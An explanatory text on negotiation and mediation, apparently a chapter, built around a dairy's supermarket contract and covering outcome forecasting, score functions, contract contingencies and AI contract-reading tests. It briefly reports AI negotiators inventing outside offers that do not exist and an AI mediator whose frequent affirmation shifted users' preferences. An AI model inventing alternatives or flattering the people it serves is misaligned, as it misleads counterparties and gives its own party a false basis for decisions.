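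The forecasts were correct 61% of the time. Always guessing "settlement", the most common outcome in the test cases, would have been correct 45% of the time. A simpler model that used little more than the type of court, dispute and parties reached 58%. When the full model gave a win or a loss a chance above 90%, it was correct 95 to 97% of the time, but only about one document in twenty received such a forecast.

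The outcomes of similar earlier cases helped the model most. Injury claims and other torts were the easiest to predict. Business disputes and cases with a company on either side were among the hardest. For the hardest cases, extra information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers barely improved the forecast, and on average the forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on. Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the law is unsettled in these cases or whether the outcome depends on things that only the parties know. If it depends on what the parties know, a party that is honest with itself might predict the outcome better than the model.

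Even a perfect forecast of this kind isn't enough to estimate the fallback, because it predicts the outcome but not the amount. It also counts settlement as an outcome, while a party deciding whether to refuse an offer wants to know what happens if it doesn't settle.

When valuing a fallback, *calibration* matters more than the number of correct guesses. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. If a plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning 100,000 dollars, the claim is worth 60,000 dollars before costs, even though a forecaster who predicts a win in such cases will be wrong four times in ten. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) presents a well-calibrated model of the US Supreme Court. The model predicted 82% of cases correctly in the term that began in October 2024, compared with 76% for the leading crowd of human forecasters.

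General-purpose language models have a more mixed record. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every case argued in the following term. Much of the models' accuracy about individual justices came from the court's usual ideological line-up, and they predicted ideological splits too often. Knowledge of that line-up would not help a tenant predict the outcome of a small-claims case.

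Manathunga and Doan (2026) found in *Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models* that off-the-shelf models matched or beat specialised programs at predicting dispute outcomes in North Carolina, but only when given enough context, such as the full findings of fact. A tribunal normally writes those findings when it decides the case, so an injured worker weighing an offer does not have them yet.

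Lawyers seem to treat the forecasts accordingly. In an early 2026 survey of 300 US law firms, described in Bardash's *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool*, 62% said that AI could predict results with some limitations, and 17% said that it was not accurate enough. Firms more often used it to look for holes in their own reasoning. This is close to the exercise that worked on the MBA students, and it is easier for a model than giving a reliable percentage. A forecast that the other side volunteers deserves more suspicion, because they probably wouldn't have shared an unfavourable one.

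### Reality checks from the mediator

Mediators routinely challenge a party's hopes in private, which they call a *reality check*. An AI mediator might tell the dairy that wholesale milk prices have fallen or that the wholesaler often pays late. If the claim is true, the dairy should lower its estimate. But the mediator chooses which facts to mention and when, and it usually works toward an agreement.

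Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle diplomacy*, model a mediator who controls what the parties learn. In their simplest example, a seller owns an asset that a buyer may want. Neither knows yet what the asset is worth to him or her, and each value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller's value is also the seller's fallback value, since without a sale the seller keeps the asset. The procedure works like this:

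1. The mediator fixes a price of 0.5.
2. The mediator lets each side discover its own value gradually, from the extremes inwards. At time *t*, each side learns whether its value is exactly *t*, exactly 1 − *t*, or somewhere in between.
3. The first side to discover its value decides for both whether the sale goes ahead. If both discover their values at the same moment, a coin toss picks the one who decides.

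A seller who learns that their value is low sells, and a buyer who learns that theirs is high buys. The asset is therefore traded exactly when the buyer values it more, and the two sides together get the full gains from trade of 1/6. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this is impossible when the parties know their own values from the start. It is possible here because they don't, and the mediator limits what they learn.

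Suppose the asset is worth 0.7 to the seller and 0.9 to the buyer. The buyer learns their own value at time 0.1 and buys at 0.5. At that moment the seller knows only that the asset's value to them lies between 0.1 and 0.9, with an average of 0.5, so selling at that price looks like neither a gain nor a loss. In fact the seller loses 0.2, and would have refused the sale had they known their value. One side loses in this way in half of all sales, although each side expects to gain 1/12 from the procedure as a whole.

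The mediator in this model is benevolent, never lies and maximises the total gain, but the procedure works only because it keeps a party from learning its fallback value too early. A real mediator has less control, because the dairy can phone the wholesaler at any time and, unlike the seller in the model, can still refuse the agreement at the end.

A mediator can also shift an estimate by mentioning only some of the facts, even if they are all true. Suppose the wholesaler's yearly payments to a dairy over the past five years, listed from lowest to highest, were 370,000, 385,000, 400,000, 415,000 and 430,000 euros, with no trend over time. If the mediator mentioned only the two worst years and the dairy relied on them, it would cut its estimate from the five-year average of 400,000 to 377,500 and accept a contract worth 390,000. The dairy can avoid this by asking for the other three years'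 figures. It should also separate facts it can verify, such as a price cut, from remarks like "you may be too optimistic", which give it no new reason to change its estimate.

A proposer may also have its own estimate of each party's fallback and build it into the terms. The plan for a 2026 experiment, *Online Dispute Resolution*, describes a platform that divides 100 points between two people. It predicts each person's fallback, *p*₁ and *p*₂, from what that person asked for. If the predictions add up to more than 100, the platform recommends breaking off the talks. Otherwise it recommends giving each person

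*pᵢ* + (100 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)/2.

If the platform predicts fallbacks of 30 and 50, it recommends shares of 40 and 60. If the second person can get 65 elsewhere, they should refuse, even if the formula looks fair. A recommendation may be low only because the platform underestimated the person's fallback.

### Invented alternatives

AI negotiators sometimes claim to have alternatives that don't exist. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested four small OpenAI models in a negotiation over the price of a house, with 100 negotiations per model and the same model playing both buyer and seller. o4-mini invented an alternative 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5% of the time, compared with 3% for people in the same scenario. Invented alternatives were more common when the prompts left out details about the house and its neighbourhood. All four models are now old, so these rates may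 not hold for current ones.

If the supermarket's agent invents a cheaper supplier, the dairy may be afraid to ask for more, but the result of its own check doesn't change. An invention by the dairy's own delegate can do more damage. Suppose the delegate falsely tells the supermarket that an exporter has offered 450,000 euros, then includes the claim in its report to the dairy. The dairy may turn down a contract worth 440,000 euros in favour of a buyer who doesn't exist. This risk is a good reason to list the evidence for each alternative beside it, and to ask for the exporter's written offer.

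### When a second quote is worth its price

Suppose the wholesaler hasn't committed to a price. The dairy's best estimate of the fallback is still 400,000 euros, but its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40,000. The supermarket's contract is worth 440,000, one standard deviation above that estimate. There is about a 16% chance that the fallback is worth more than the contract, because that share of a bell curve's area lies more than one standard deviation above the mean.

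If the dairy has to answer today, it should sign anyway, because the contract is still worth more on average. The 16% matters if the dairy can still find out more. A firm quote from the wholesaler would change its decision only if the price turned out to be above 440,000, and in those cases it would be above by about 21,000 on average. The quote is therefore worth

0.16 × 21,000 ≈ 3,300 euros.

The dairy should pay less than this for it or do without. The result is the same if the wholesaler's 400,000 is already firm and the dairy is thinking of approaching a second wholesaler whose price is equally uncertain.

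The value of a quote depends heavily on how close the decision is:

| Value of the contract | Chance that the fallback is better | Average advantage of the fallback when it is better | Value of a firm quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 50% | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| 420,000 | 31% | 26,000 | 7,900 |
| 440,000 | 16% | 21,000 | 3,300 |
| 480,000 | 2% | 15,000 | 300 |

The values are symmetric around 400,000. Without the quote, the dairy would refuse a contract worth 380,000. The quote is again worth 7,900 in this case, because it might reveal that the wholesaler pays less than 380,000.

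A vague quote is worth less than a firm one. If the wholesaler's answer still leaves a standard deviation of 20,000, its value for the 440,000 contract falls from 3,300 to about 2,100. If waiting a week carries a 5% chance that the supermarket withdraws, the delay costs the dairy about 2,200 euros on average. The dairy could then spend up to about 1,200 on getting a firm quote, but the vague one would not be worth waiting for even if it were free.

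## Writing down preferences so that a proposal can be scored

To estimate its fallback, the dairy turned a price, a transport bill and a late payment into a single figure. It now needs to do the same for any terms the supermarket proposes. A *score function* is a rule that turns the terms of a deal into one number showing how much the deal is worth to a party. A party that writes down the rule before it reads the proposal is less likely to adjust its preferences to suit terms it already likes.

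### Listing the issues and weighting them

A common recipe comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options that are good in different ways. The UK civil service explains it in the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024). Adapted to a contract, it goes like this:

1. List the issues that matter, each only once. Delivery days matter to the dairy because they affect its transport costs, so it shouldn't list both.
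2. Fix a range for each issue, from the worst terms the party might plausibly get to the best.
3. Ask what a move from the worst end to the best is worth if everything else stays the same. The answer is the issue's *weight*.

The worth of a deal is then

V = V₀ + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

V₀ is the value of a deal with the worst terms on every issue. Each w is an issue's weight, and each v scores the deal's terms on that issue from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

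Suppose the dairy would sell the supermarket a million litres a year, and five issues are open:

| Issue | Worst | Best | Weight in euros | Proposal | Euros added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per litre | 38 cents | 42 cents | 40,000 | 40 cents | 20,000 |
| Transport | Dairy delivers to every shop | Supermarket collects | 24,000 | Dairy delivers to one depot | 12,000 |
| Unsold milk | Dairy refunds all of it | Dairy refunds none | 13,000 | Dairy refunds half | 6,500 |
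| Payment | After 90 days | On delivery | 4,500 | After 30 days | 3,000 |
| Sales bonus | None | 100,000 at a 60% chance | 60,000 | 100,000 at a 60% chance | 60,000 |

If every term were the worst possible, the dairy would sell its milk for 380,000 euros and lose 41,500 of that to transport, refunds and interest, leaving 338,500. The proposal adds 101,500 to this, so it is worth the same 440,000 as before.

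Equal steps along a range can add different amounts of value. In an example from the guide, an emergency service gains 50 points out of 100 when its capacity rises from 80 to 100 calls an hour, but only about 10 when it rises from 180 to 200. To capture these differences, the party names the level that gives half the benefit of the whole range, then does the same for the parts below and above that level, which takes three questions per issue.

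Roommates who disagree about noise and guests may not be able to put a price on either. Each can instead rank the issues by how much it matters to move from the worst outcome to the best, give the biggest move 100 points and rate the others against it. Ranking first helps because, according to the Government Analysis Function, people repeat their rankings much more reliably than their ratings. Each roommate then has to score their fallback on the same scale, because zero stands for the worst deal on the list, not for having no deal.

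A common mistake is to ask how important each issue is without mentioning its range. The dairy, having had trouble with late payers, might rate the payment date 9 out of 10 for importance and the price 10. The supermarket then offers to pay on delivery if the price drops from 40 to 39 cents. The dairy would lose a quarter of the price range, or 2.5 points, and gain a third of the payment range, or 3 points. It would therefore score the change as an improvement, although the change costs it 10,000 euros and saves it 1,500 in interest.

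Deal breakers belong outside the sum, as tests a deal has to pass before the party scores it. For example, a dairy that can produce at most 1.2 million litres can't sign a contract for 1.5 million. Payment within 60 days is probably not a deal breaker. If the dairy would wait 90 days for an extra 20,000 euros, it has a preference about payment dates, which the table already covers. A delegate that treated this preference as a deal breaker would reject deals its party wanted, so AI agents may need a reminder of the difference. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate for a user, includes a prompt that tells the model playing the user never to turn a target into a strict constraint.

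### An issue the dairy had not listed

The supermarket's contract also forbids the dairy to supply rival shops. The dairy earns 10,000 euros a year selling cream to two village shops. It had left this income out of its figures because it expected to earn it whether its milk went to the supermarket or to the wholesaler. Because the exclusivity clause would end those sales, the contract is worth 430,000 euros, and the gain falls from 40,000 to 30,000.

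The dairy can find such gaps by checking which row of its table covers each clause of the proposal. If no row covers a clause, the dairy needs to add a row for it, even if it values the clause at zero. It can add rows after reading the proposal, but it needs a reason to change an existing weight at that point.

An automated interviewer might miss a topic that matters to the person. In the roommate experiment by Bergen and Kraus, a second model checked that the conversation had covered chores, guests and quiet hours before letting it end. The researchers had supplied those three topics, so the check could not reveal that a student also cared about something else, such as the heating bill.

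### When the issues interact

Adding up the values of separate changes gives the right total only if the value of a change on one issue doesn't depend on the others. Suppose the supermarket offers to sign for three years instead of one and to buy 200,000 more litres a year. The longer contract alone would be worth an extra 5,000 euros a year to the dairy. The larger volume alone would cost it 10,000 a year, because it would need a second cooling tank that one year's sales couldn't pay for. Three years' sales would cover the tank, and the two changes together would be worth 15,000 a year. Adding up the separate values gives −5,000, so the dairy would turn the package down.

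One can repair the sum with a correction for the pair:

V = V₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₁₂x₁x₂.

Here V₀ is what the deal is worth without either change, and each x is 1 if the deal includes that change and 0 if it doesn't. With a₁ = 5,000, a₂ = −10,000 and a₁₂ = 20,000, the formula gives the right answer for all four combinations.

People often notice an interaction between issues before they can describe it. If someone asks the dairy how much more milk it would like to sell, it might answer that it depends on the length of the contract. The Government Analysis Function warns analysts not to ignore such answers and suggests redefining the issues to remove the dependence. The dairy could combine length and volume into a single issue with four options.

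If there are many interactions, it helps to draw them. In a *utility graph*, each issue is a dot with a value, and any two issues that interact are joined by a line with a correction. A party can still score a finished deal by adding up the values and corrections that apply to it.

Finding the best deal is harder, but the graph greatly reduces the work. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (Robu and Klein, 2025) gives an example with eight yes-or-no issues, which allow 2⁸ = 256 deals. One issue is linked to a group of four others and a group of three, and the two groups are otherwise unconnected. If a mediator fixes the linking issue at "yes", it can search each group separately, which takes 2⁴ + 2³ = 24 evaluations. Doing the same for "no" brings the total to 48. With two groups of ten, this method reduces the number of evaluations from 2,097,152 to 4,096.

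How much the graph reduces the search depends on how its links are distributed. In tests with 50 issues and 50 interactions, the search took about 61,000 evaluations on average when a few issues had most of the links, and about 807,000 when the links were random. The graph hardly helps if nearly every issue interacts with every other.

### How many questions it takes

The assumptions a party makes about interactions determine how many numbers it has to supply. For the ten issues with five options each from the earlier example, the totals are:

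| Assumption | Numbers to supply |
|---|---|
| No issues interact | 50 |
| One pair interacts | 75 |
| Every pair interacts | 1,175 |
| Any combination of issues may interact | 9,765,625 |

Each interacting pair adds 25 numbers, one for each combination of its options. Most parties will want to start with the first row and add only the interactions they have reason to expect.

A party that finds numbers difficult can compare deals instead. If the dairy prefers 40 cents paid after 30 days to 39.5 cents paid on delivery, then the extra half a cent is worth more to it than being paid 30 days sooner, which rules out every set of weights that implies the opposite. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues used comparisons like this in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) to learn how people weigh the goals of a transplant system,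 such as fewer deaths on the waiting list and fairness between patients. A program chose each question based on the earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per person.

The method assumes that a proposal's value to you is the sum of the values of its parts. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that without such an assumption, the information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of goals, even with only two people, neither of whom ever prefers less of anything.

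Comparing deals also takes longer than answering direct questions about their value. When Robu and Klein had a mediator look for efficient deals, it needed about 4 to 5.5 times as many questions if the parties only said which of two deals they preferred, but the parties never had to reveal what a deal was worth to them.

### Interviews by language models

Language models could shorten the process by letting people explain what they want in their own words. Huang, Lock and colleagues tried this in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) for auctions in which bidders want combinations of items. A language model acted as each bidder's go-between and asked about their preferences in plain language. In a test environment, the best design reached nearly efficient results with a fifth of the questions a classical method needed.

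But more talk does not always produce a better function. Participants in the transplant study could also explain their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models these explanations along with the answers, but none of the models predicted people's choices more accurately than the simple weighted sum did.

General interviews did even worse in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026). A model interviewed 46 adults about their lives for about an hour each, and they then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 read each transcript and tried to predict that person's answers. It was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person and 40.7% for guessing the other participants' most common answer. Follow-up questions tailored to each person worked no better than four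 fixed ones.

The transcripts did help the model guess people's personality types. But for 85% of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues examined, the transcript contained nothing that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. A question about refunds for unsold milk has a more definite answer than a moral dilemma does. Still, to learn how a party would trade one thing for another, an interviewer should ask about that trade directly, as in the weighting questions.

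An interviewer can also change the preferences it is meant to record. Bergen and Kraus's automated mediator inferred students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, but 36.6% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the humans' messages. After talking to it, students rated the disputed issues as more important than before, by an average of 0.20 points on a five-point scale, while those who talked to a human rated them 0.36 points lower. The two groups had only 20 and 18 students, so this is weak evidence that affirmation caused the difference, but the risk is plausible. A student who leaves the interview overrating the importance of quiet hours may refuse a house agreement that he or she would have been happy with.

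The second model, which screened messages, at first rejected only 2.6% of them, perhaps because one friendly remark seems harmless when judged by itself. The researchers then made it stricter and told the first model to question vague answers and push back where useful. In a new group of 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%.

### Preferences that change

People's stated preferences change even without a flattering interviewer. In the refund dispute studied by Hale and Gratch, sellers stated their preferences over the four issues before and after the dispute. The average rank correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For comparison, the correlation would be 0.6 if a seller's first and second priorities changed places and so did the third and fourth. A seller who had cared most about keeping the money might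 now care most about getting the hostile review removed.

Some of the sellers may have learned during the dispute what they wanted, and others may have been angry. They also had little reason to hold firm preferences, because they were role-playing a dispute over someone else's basketball jersey. A dairy that knows its transport costs should have more stable preferences about transport, but perhaps not about giving up two shops it has supplied for twenty years.

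If the answers differ from one day to the next, the dairy can score the proposal with both sets of weights. A gain that is positive with both is fairly safe. If it is positive with only one, the dairy needs to decide which answers it stands by before it signs. A dairy with several owners must also decide whose answers go into the table.

### What the mediator needs to see

The party can keep its score function secret, because the check requires it only to announce yes or no. But secrecy can mean missing trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose the supermarket's lorries already pass the dairy half empty, so collecting the milk would cost the supermarket only 4,000 euros, while collection is worth 12,000 to the dairy. If the supermarket collected the milk and paid 0.8 cents less per litre, the dairy would give up 8,000 and gain 12,000, while the supermarket would save 8,000 and spend 4,000.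 Both would be 4,000 better off, but a mediator that doesn't know either company's transport costs would find this trade only by luck.

Bergen and Kraus acknowledge the same limit in their system, which talks to one party and has no information about the others' preferences. The mediators in the refund dispute could see the points representing both sides' preferences. Even so, the human mediators suggested a trade at only 7% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 38% for the AI mediator. The human mediators were novices hired through an online platform, and professionals might have done better. In disputes where the two sides cared about different things, sellers scored more points with the AI mediator than with a human one.

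A party can share part of its function. A mediator can use the weights to look for trades, while V₀ and the fallback value reveal how little the party would accept. The dairy could therefore disclose that collection is worth 12,000 to it and keep the 400,000 private. If the weights leak, the supermarket may charge more for collection, but it still won't know the lowest overall offer the dairy would accept. Keeping the weights completely secret is difficult anyway, because a party's offers and remarks reveal some of them. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) presents a method that uses a language model to estimate them.

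### Testing the score function

A bad scoring function produces scores that look as precise as those of a good one. *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support* describes experiments in which people negotiating for someone else often got even the order of that person's preferences wrong. A contract that a bad function rates as satisfying may be weak or even unprofitable.

One test is to invent five deals, rank them by hand and only then calculate their scores. The deals should involve real trade-offs, so that none is better than another on every issue. The dairy's manager might get this result:

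| Deal | Score in euros | Rank by score | Rank by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusivity, supermarket collects, 39 cents | 442,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 41 cents, payment after 90 days | 437,000 | 2 | 3 |
| No exclusivity, payment on delivery, dairy refunds all unsold milk | 435,000 | 3 | 4 |
| The proposal as it stands | 430,000 | 4 | 5 |
| No exclusivity, no bonus, 42 cents | 400,000 | 5 | 1 |

Any terms not mentioned are the same as in the proposal. The manager and the function rank four of the deals in the same order, but the manager's favourite is the one without a bonus, which the function puts last. Most likely, the manager doesn't believe in the 60% chance, in which case the bonus is worth less than the 60,000 in the table. The manager may also have underestimated how much money the bonus represents. The dairy can't tell from the test which ranking is wrong, but it now knows to check the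 value of the bonus. A perfect match would be reassuring, since a random ranking of five deals agrees with the scores only once in 120 times.

The dairy should also put its fallback through the function. The wholesaler pays 42.5 cents after 90 days and takes no refunds, and delivery costs the dairy 12,000. The function values this at

425,000 − 12,000 − 4,500 = 408,500 euros,

which is 8,500 more than the dairy's own estimate. The table has no row for the 2% chance that the buyer never pays. If the supermarket might also fail to pay, the dairy has overvalued the contract as well.

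Asking for the same trade-off in both directions can catch careless weights. If the dairy would accept 0.15 cents less per litre to be paid 30 days sooner, it should want about 0.15 cents more to be paid 30 days later. A large difference between the two figures suggests that the dairy was guessing.

Finally, the dairy can work out how wrong a weight would have to be to change the decision. Because the gain is 30,000 euros, refusing would be better only if exclusivity cost the dairy more than 40,000 euros instead of 10,000. The payment date could not change the decision, because waiting 90 days would cost only 3,000 euros more than waiting the proposed 30. The dairy would do better to spend its remaining time on the bonus, which accounts for 60,000 euros of the contract's value and could change the decision.

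## Working out what the contract terms do

The dairy's score function puts a value on outcomes, such as driving the milk to one depot or waiting 30 days for payment. A contract consists of clauses, so the dairy has to work out which outcomes they lead to before it can use the function. So far it has relied mostly on the mediator's one-page summary, and on that basis it valued the contract at 430,000 euros, a gain of 30,000.

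### From clauses to payoffs

The work takes four steps:

1. Collect the whole binding text, including schedules, price lists and any outside document that a clause brings into the contract, such as the supermarket's delivery rules. A summary normally has no legal force of its own, and many contracts include a clause that cancels all earlier promises and explanations.
2. Replace each defined term with its definition, and follow every cross-reference to the clause it leads to.
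3. List the events that change who owes what. Words like "if", "unless", "except", "subject to" and "may" usually mark them. For each event, note who decides whether it has happened, who then pays, and how much.
4. Calculate what the party would end up with in each event, and weight the results by their probabilities.

The other side controls some of these events. If the supermarket can end the contract at a month's notice, it will probably do so when milk has become cheaper elsewhere, which is also when the wholesaler is likely to pay the dairy less. The dairy should value the clause by what it could earn in a year when milk prices are low, because using an average year would make the clause look harmless.

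### Contingencies that are easy to miss

A contingency is an event that changes what the parties owe each other. The dairy could read its whole contract and still overlook a contingency.

The clause that matters may be a long way from the term it alters. On page 2, the dairy finds the volume it expected:

> "The Supplier shall deliver one million litres of milk in each Contract Year."

On page 31, in a schedule about quality control, it finds a penalty:

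> "If the Accepted Volume in a Contract Year is below 950,000 litres, the Supplier shall pay €60,000."

The summary included only the million-litre figure. The dairy's output fell below 950,000 litres in four of the past twenty years, so the dairy first estimates a 20% chance of paying the penalty.

Two clauses can also create a contingency together. When the dairy looks up the definition of "Accepted Volume", it learns that this leaves out any milk the supermarket turns away under clause 11:

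> "The Buyer may refuse any delivery that arrives warmer than 6 °C."

A faulty cooling unit could now cost the dairy 60,000 euros on top of the spoiled milk, even though clause 11 doesn't mention the penalty and the penalty clause doesn't mention temperature. The dairy finds one more year in its records in which warm deliveries would have taken it below 950,000 litres, bringing the total to five years in twenty, or 25%.

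Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted conflicts between distant sections of long documents to test whether language models would notice. In a software agreement, for example, one section capped what a company would have to pay, and another left its liability for data breaches unlimited. Someone who read only the first section would badly underestimate the worst case.

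The hardest contingencies to find are the ones that no clause covers:

> "The Supplier shall deliver the milk to the Buyer's regional depot."

If the supermarket moves the depot 80 kilometres further away, the contract doesn't settle who pays for the extra fuel. *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs* (Rasmusen, 2001) notes that courts fill such gaps with default rules meant for a typical contract, so a gap can have large consequences that nobody wrote down. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites the construction company Perini, whose contract with a casino lacked a waiver of consequential damages, a clause that rules out claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. The omission cost Perini 14.5 million dollars, more than twenty times its fee.

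The dairy has to start from possible events to find gaps in the contract, because searching the text won't reveal what is missing. It can go through a year of its own work, ask what would happen if a tanker broke down, a disease closed the farm or the supermarket changed owners, and look for the clause that covers each case. When the dairy asks about the depot, the supermarket agrees to put the depot's current address in the contract.

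### What the penalty does to the gain

The penalty costs the dairy 0.25 × 60,000 = 15,000 euros on average. The contract is therefore worth 415,000, and the gain falls from 30,000 to 15,000. The missing milk hardly affects the comparison, because the dairy couldn't have sold it to the wholesaler either.

If the dairy accepts the mediator's 60% for the bonus for now, and assumes that the bonus and the shortfall are unrelated, the contract can turn out in four ways:

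| Bonus | Shortfall | Chance | Dairy earns | Compared with the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 45% | 470,000 | +70,000 |
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 410,000 | +10,000 |
| No | No | 30% | 370,000 | −30,000 |
| No | Yes | 10% | 310,000 | −90,000 |

The weighted average of the last column is 15,000. In reality, a shortage of milk might also make the supermarket miss its sales threshold. The two middle rows would then be less likely and the first and last more likely, but the average would stay the same as long as the chance of each event didn't change.

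This works only because the two payments add together. If the supermarket owed the bonus only in years without a shortfall, the dairy would lose another 100,000 in the second row. That would cost it 0.15 × 100,000 = 15,000 on average and cancel the whole gain. It therefore helps to look first for clauses that refer to each other.

### Why parties stop reading

The dairy could always look further. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the contract contains one more problem, which would cost it 30,000 euros. A lawyer charges 300 euros an hour and, if the problem exists, has an even chance of finding it in any hour of reading. Once the lawyer finds it, the dairy can have it removed. Each hour that turns up nothing makes it less likely that there is anything to find:

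| Hours read without finding anything | Chance that a problem remains | Value of the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 11% | 1,700 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 880 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 450 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 230 |

The fifth hour would cost more than it is worth, so the dairy should stop after four and accept a 1.5% chance of an expensive surprise.

*Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) builds an economic theory on this kind of stopping. The parties start from a standard contract. They know it may not suit them, but not in what way, and finding out takes mental effort. Tirole distinguishes what people could foresee from what they do foresee. For example, everyone knows the oil price can rise, but two companies may still sign a contract without thinking to link their price to it.

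The theory also explains why the dairy shouldn't count on the supermarket to point out problems. Suppose nobody had noticed the gap about the depot, and that moving it would cost the dairy 10,000 euros. The supermarket could spare the dairy this cost by spending 2,000 to keep the old depot open for milk, so renegotiating would save the two companies 8,000 between them. If they split the saving equally, the dairy would pay the supermarket 6,000, which covers the 2,000 expense and half of the saving. A supermarket that had spotted the gap before signing could therefore make 4,000 by keeping quiet. It would have a reason to speak up only if the dairy was already charging it more than 4,000 extra to allow for such surprises.

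Of the dairy's 6,000 loss, 4,000 goes to the other company, so the two companies together lose only 2,000. Each side may therefore spend more on studying the contract than is best for the two combined. This doesn't give the dairy a reason to stop studying it sooner, because the dairy would bear the full 6,000 itself.

Rasmusen treats reading as a game between the party that adds a clause and the party that has to accept it. Suppose the supermarket can add either a clause that helps both companies and earns it 10,000 euros, or a trap that earns it 25,000 and costs the dairy 30,000. Reading the clause costs the dairy 1,200. If the dairy always read, the supermarket would never set traps and the reading would be wasted. If the dairy never read, every clause would be a trap. Leaving aside the cost of writing clauses, there is a balance between the two:

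- 4% of the clauses are traps. Accepting a clause unread then costs the dairy 0.04 × 30,000 = 1,200 on average, the same as reading it.
- The dairy reads 60% of the clauses. A trap then earns the supermarket 0.4 × 25,000 = 10,000 on average, the same as a useful clause.

If software that recognised every trap cut the cost of reading to 300 euros, only 1% of the clauses would be traps. The supermarket would set no traps if it were certain that the dairy's lawyer read everything. Rasmusen concludes that a company lawyer can be worth the salary without ever finding a flaw.

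An AI mediator may write a bad clause by accident, and Rasmusen finds that the effort of reading a contract matters in much the same way when the drafter has no choice about the quality of the clause. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, cheap language models write nearly 9,000 contract clauses. A panel of three models, one of which had also written some of the clauses, rated 36% of the clauses ambiguous or risky and 23% problematic or possibly unenforceable. People checked about a tenth of the results. Many of the faulty clauses looked professional. One limited a provider's liability to the fees paid but left out the usual exceptions, such as fraud. Larger models might do better, but good writing doesn't prove that anyone has thought a clause through.

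### How seldom people read standard terms

For most consumers, it seems rational to read almost none of a contract. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

Some economists argue that a few careful readers protect everyone else, because a seller that can't tell who reads must offer all its customers decent terms or lose the readers. In one well-known model, this works if a third of buyers are informed. An earlier version of the study, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009), estimated that a software company would do better to lose every customer who reads the terms than to offer a single buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support.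 This would probably be true even with ten times as many readers. Reputation may still keep sellers honest, and the shoppers did take some care, since they were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free products.

Making the terms more visible hardly helps. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that shoppers opened licences at almost the same rate however prominently the seller displayed them. Those who did read were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided as when they were not. They may not have worked out what the terms could cost them, or the amounts may have been too small to matter.

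A dairy with 400,000 euros at stake has far more reason to read its contract than someone buying photo-editing software. It also has less protection if it doesn't. An AI mediator can write a new contract for every pair of companies, so no other customer will have read the dairy's.

### What AI readers find

A language model can read fifty pages in seconds and costs far less than a lawyer. How much it finds is another matter, and researchers have tested this by planting flaws in contracts. Roy Choudhury and colleagues used a language model to produce more than 7,500 flawed contracts for their test, CLAUSE. It covers five types of flaw:

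| Type of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Shall deliver" becomes "shall make every effort to deliver" |
| Omission | A passage needed to enforce an obligation disappears |
| Misaligned terminology | A defined term changes its meaning halfway through |
| Structural flaw | A cross-reference leads to the wrong clause |
| Inconsistency | Two sections set different payment deadlines |

Each type has two versions, one that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law, which makes ten categories.

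Four models from 2024 and 2025 had to say whether a contract contained a flaw. On CUAD, a widely used collection of commercial contracts, none was right more than 55% of the time in any category, which is close to guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught over 90% of the flawed contracts, but only because it flagged almost every contract. Slightly less than half of the contracts it flagged had a planted flaw, though some of the others may have had flaws already, since real contracts aren't perfect. When the models had to explain what was wrong, they scored around 4 out of 5 for clarity but about 2 for completeness. They also named the right law less than 14% of the time.

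CLAUSE tests whether a model notices that something is wrong, while *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it can find a clause that the reader asks about. *ContractEval* gave 19 models 102 contracts from CUAD and asked about 41 types of clause, such as renewal terms and limits on liability, for a total of 4,128 questions. The models had to quote the relevant sentences or answer that there were none. GPT-4.1 mini scored highest, at 0.644 on a scale where 1 means finding every relevant clause with no false alarms. A separate comparison of GPT-4.1 mini and an open model, Gemma 3 12B, showed that scores varied widely by type of clause. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 at finding which country's or state's law applies, but both models scored close to zero on two terms that can be very expensive to miss, unlimited liability and the notice needed to stop a contract from renewing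 automatically.

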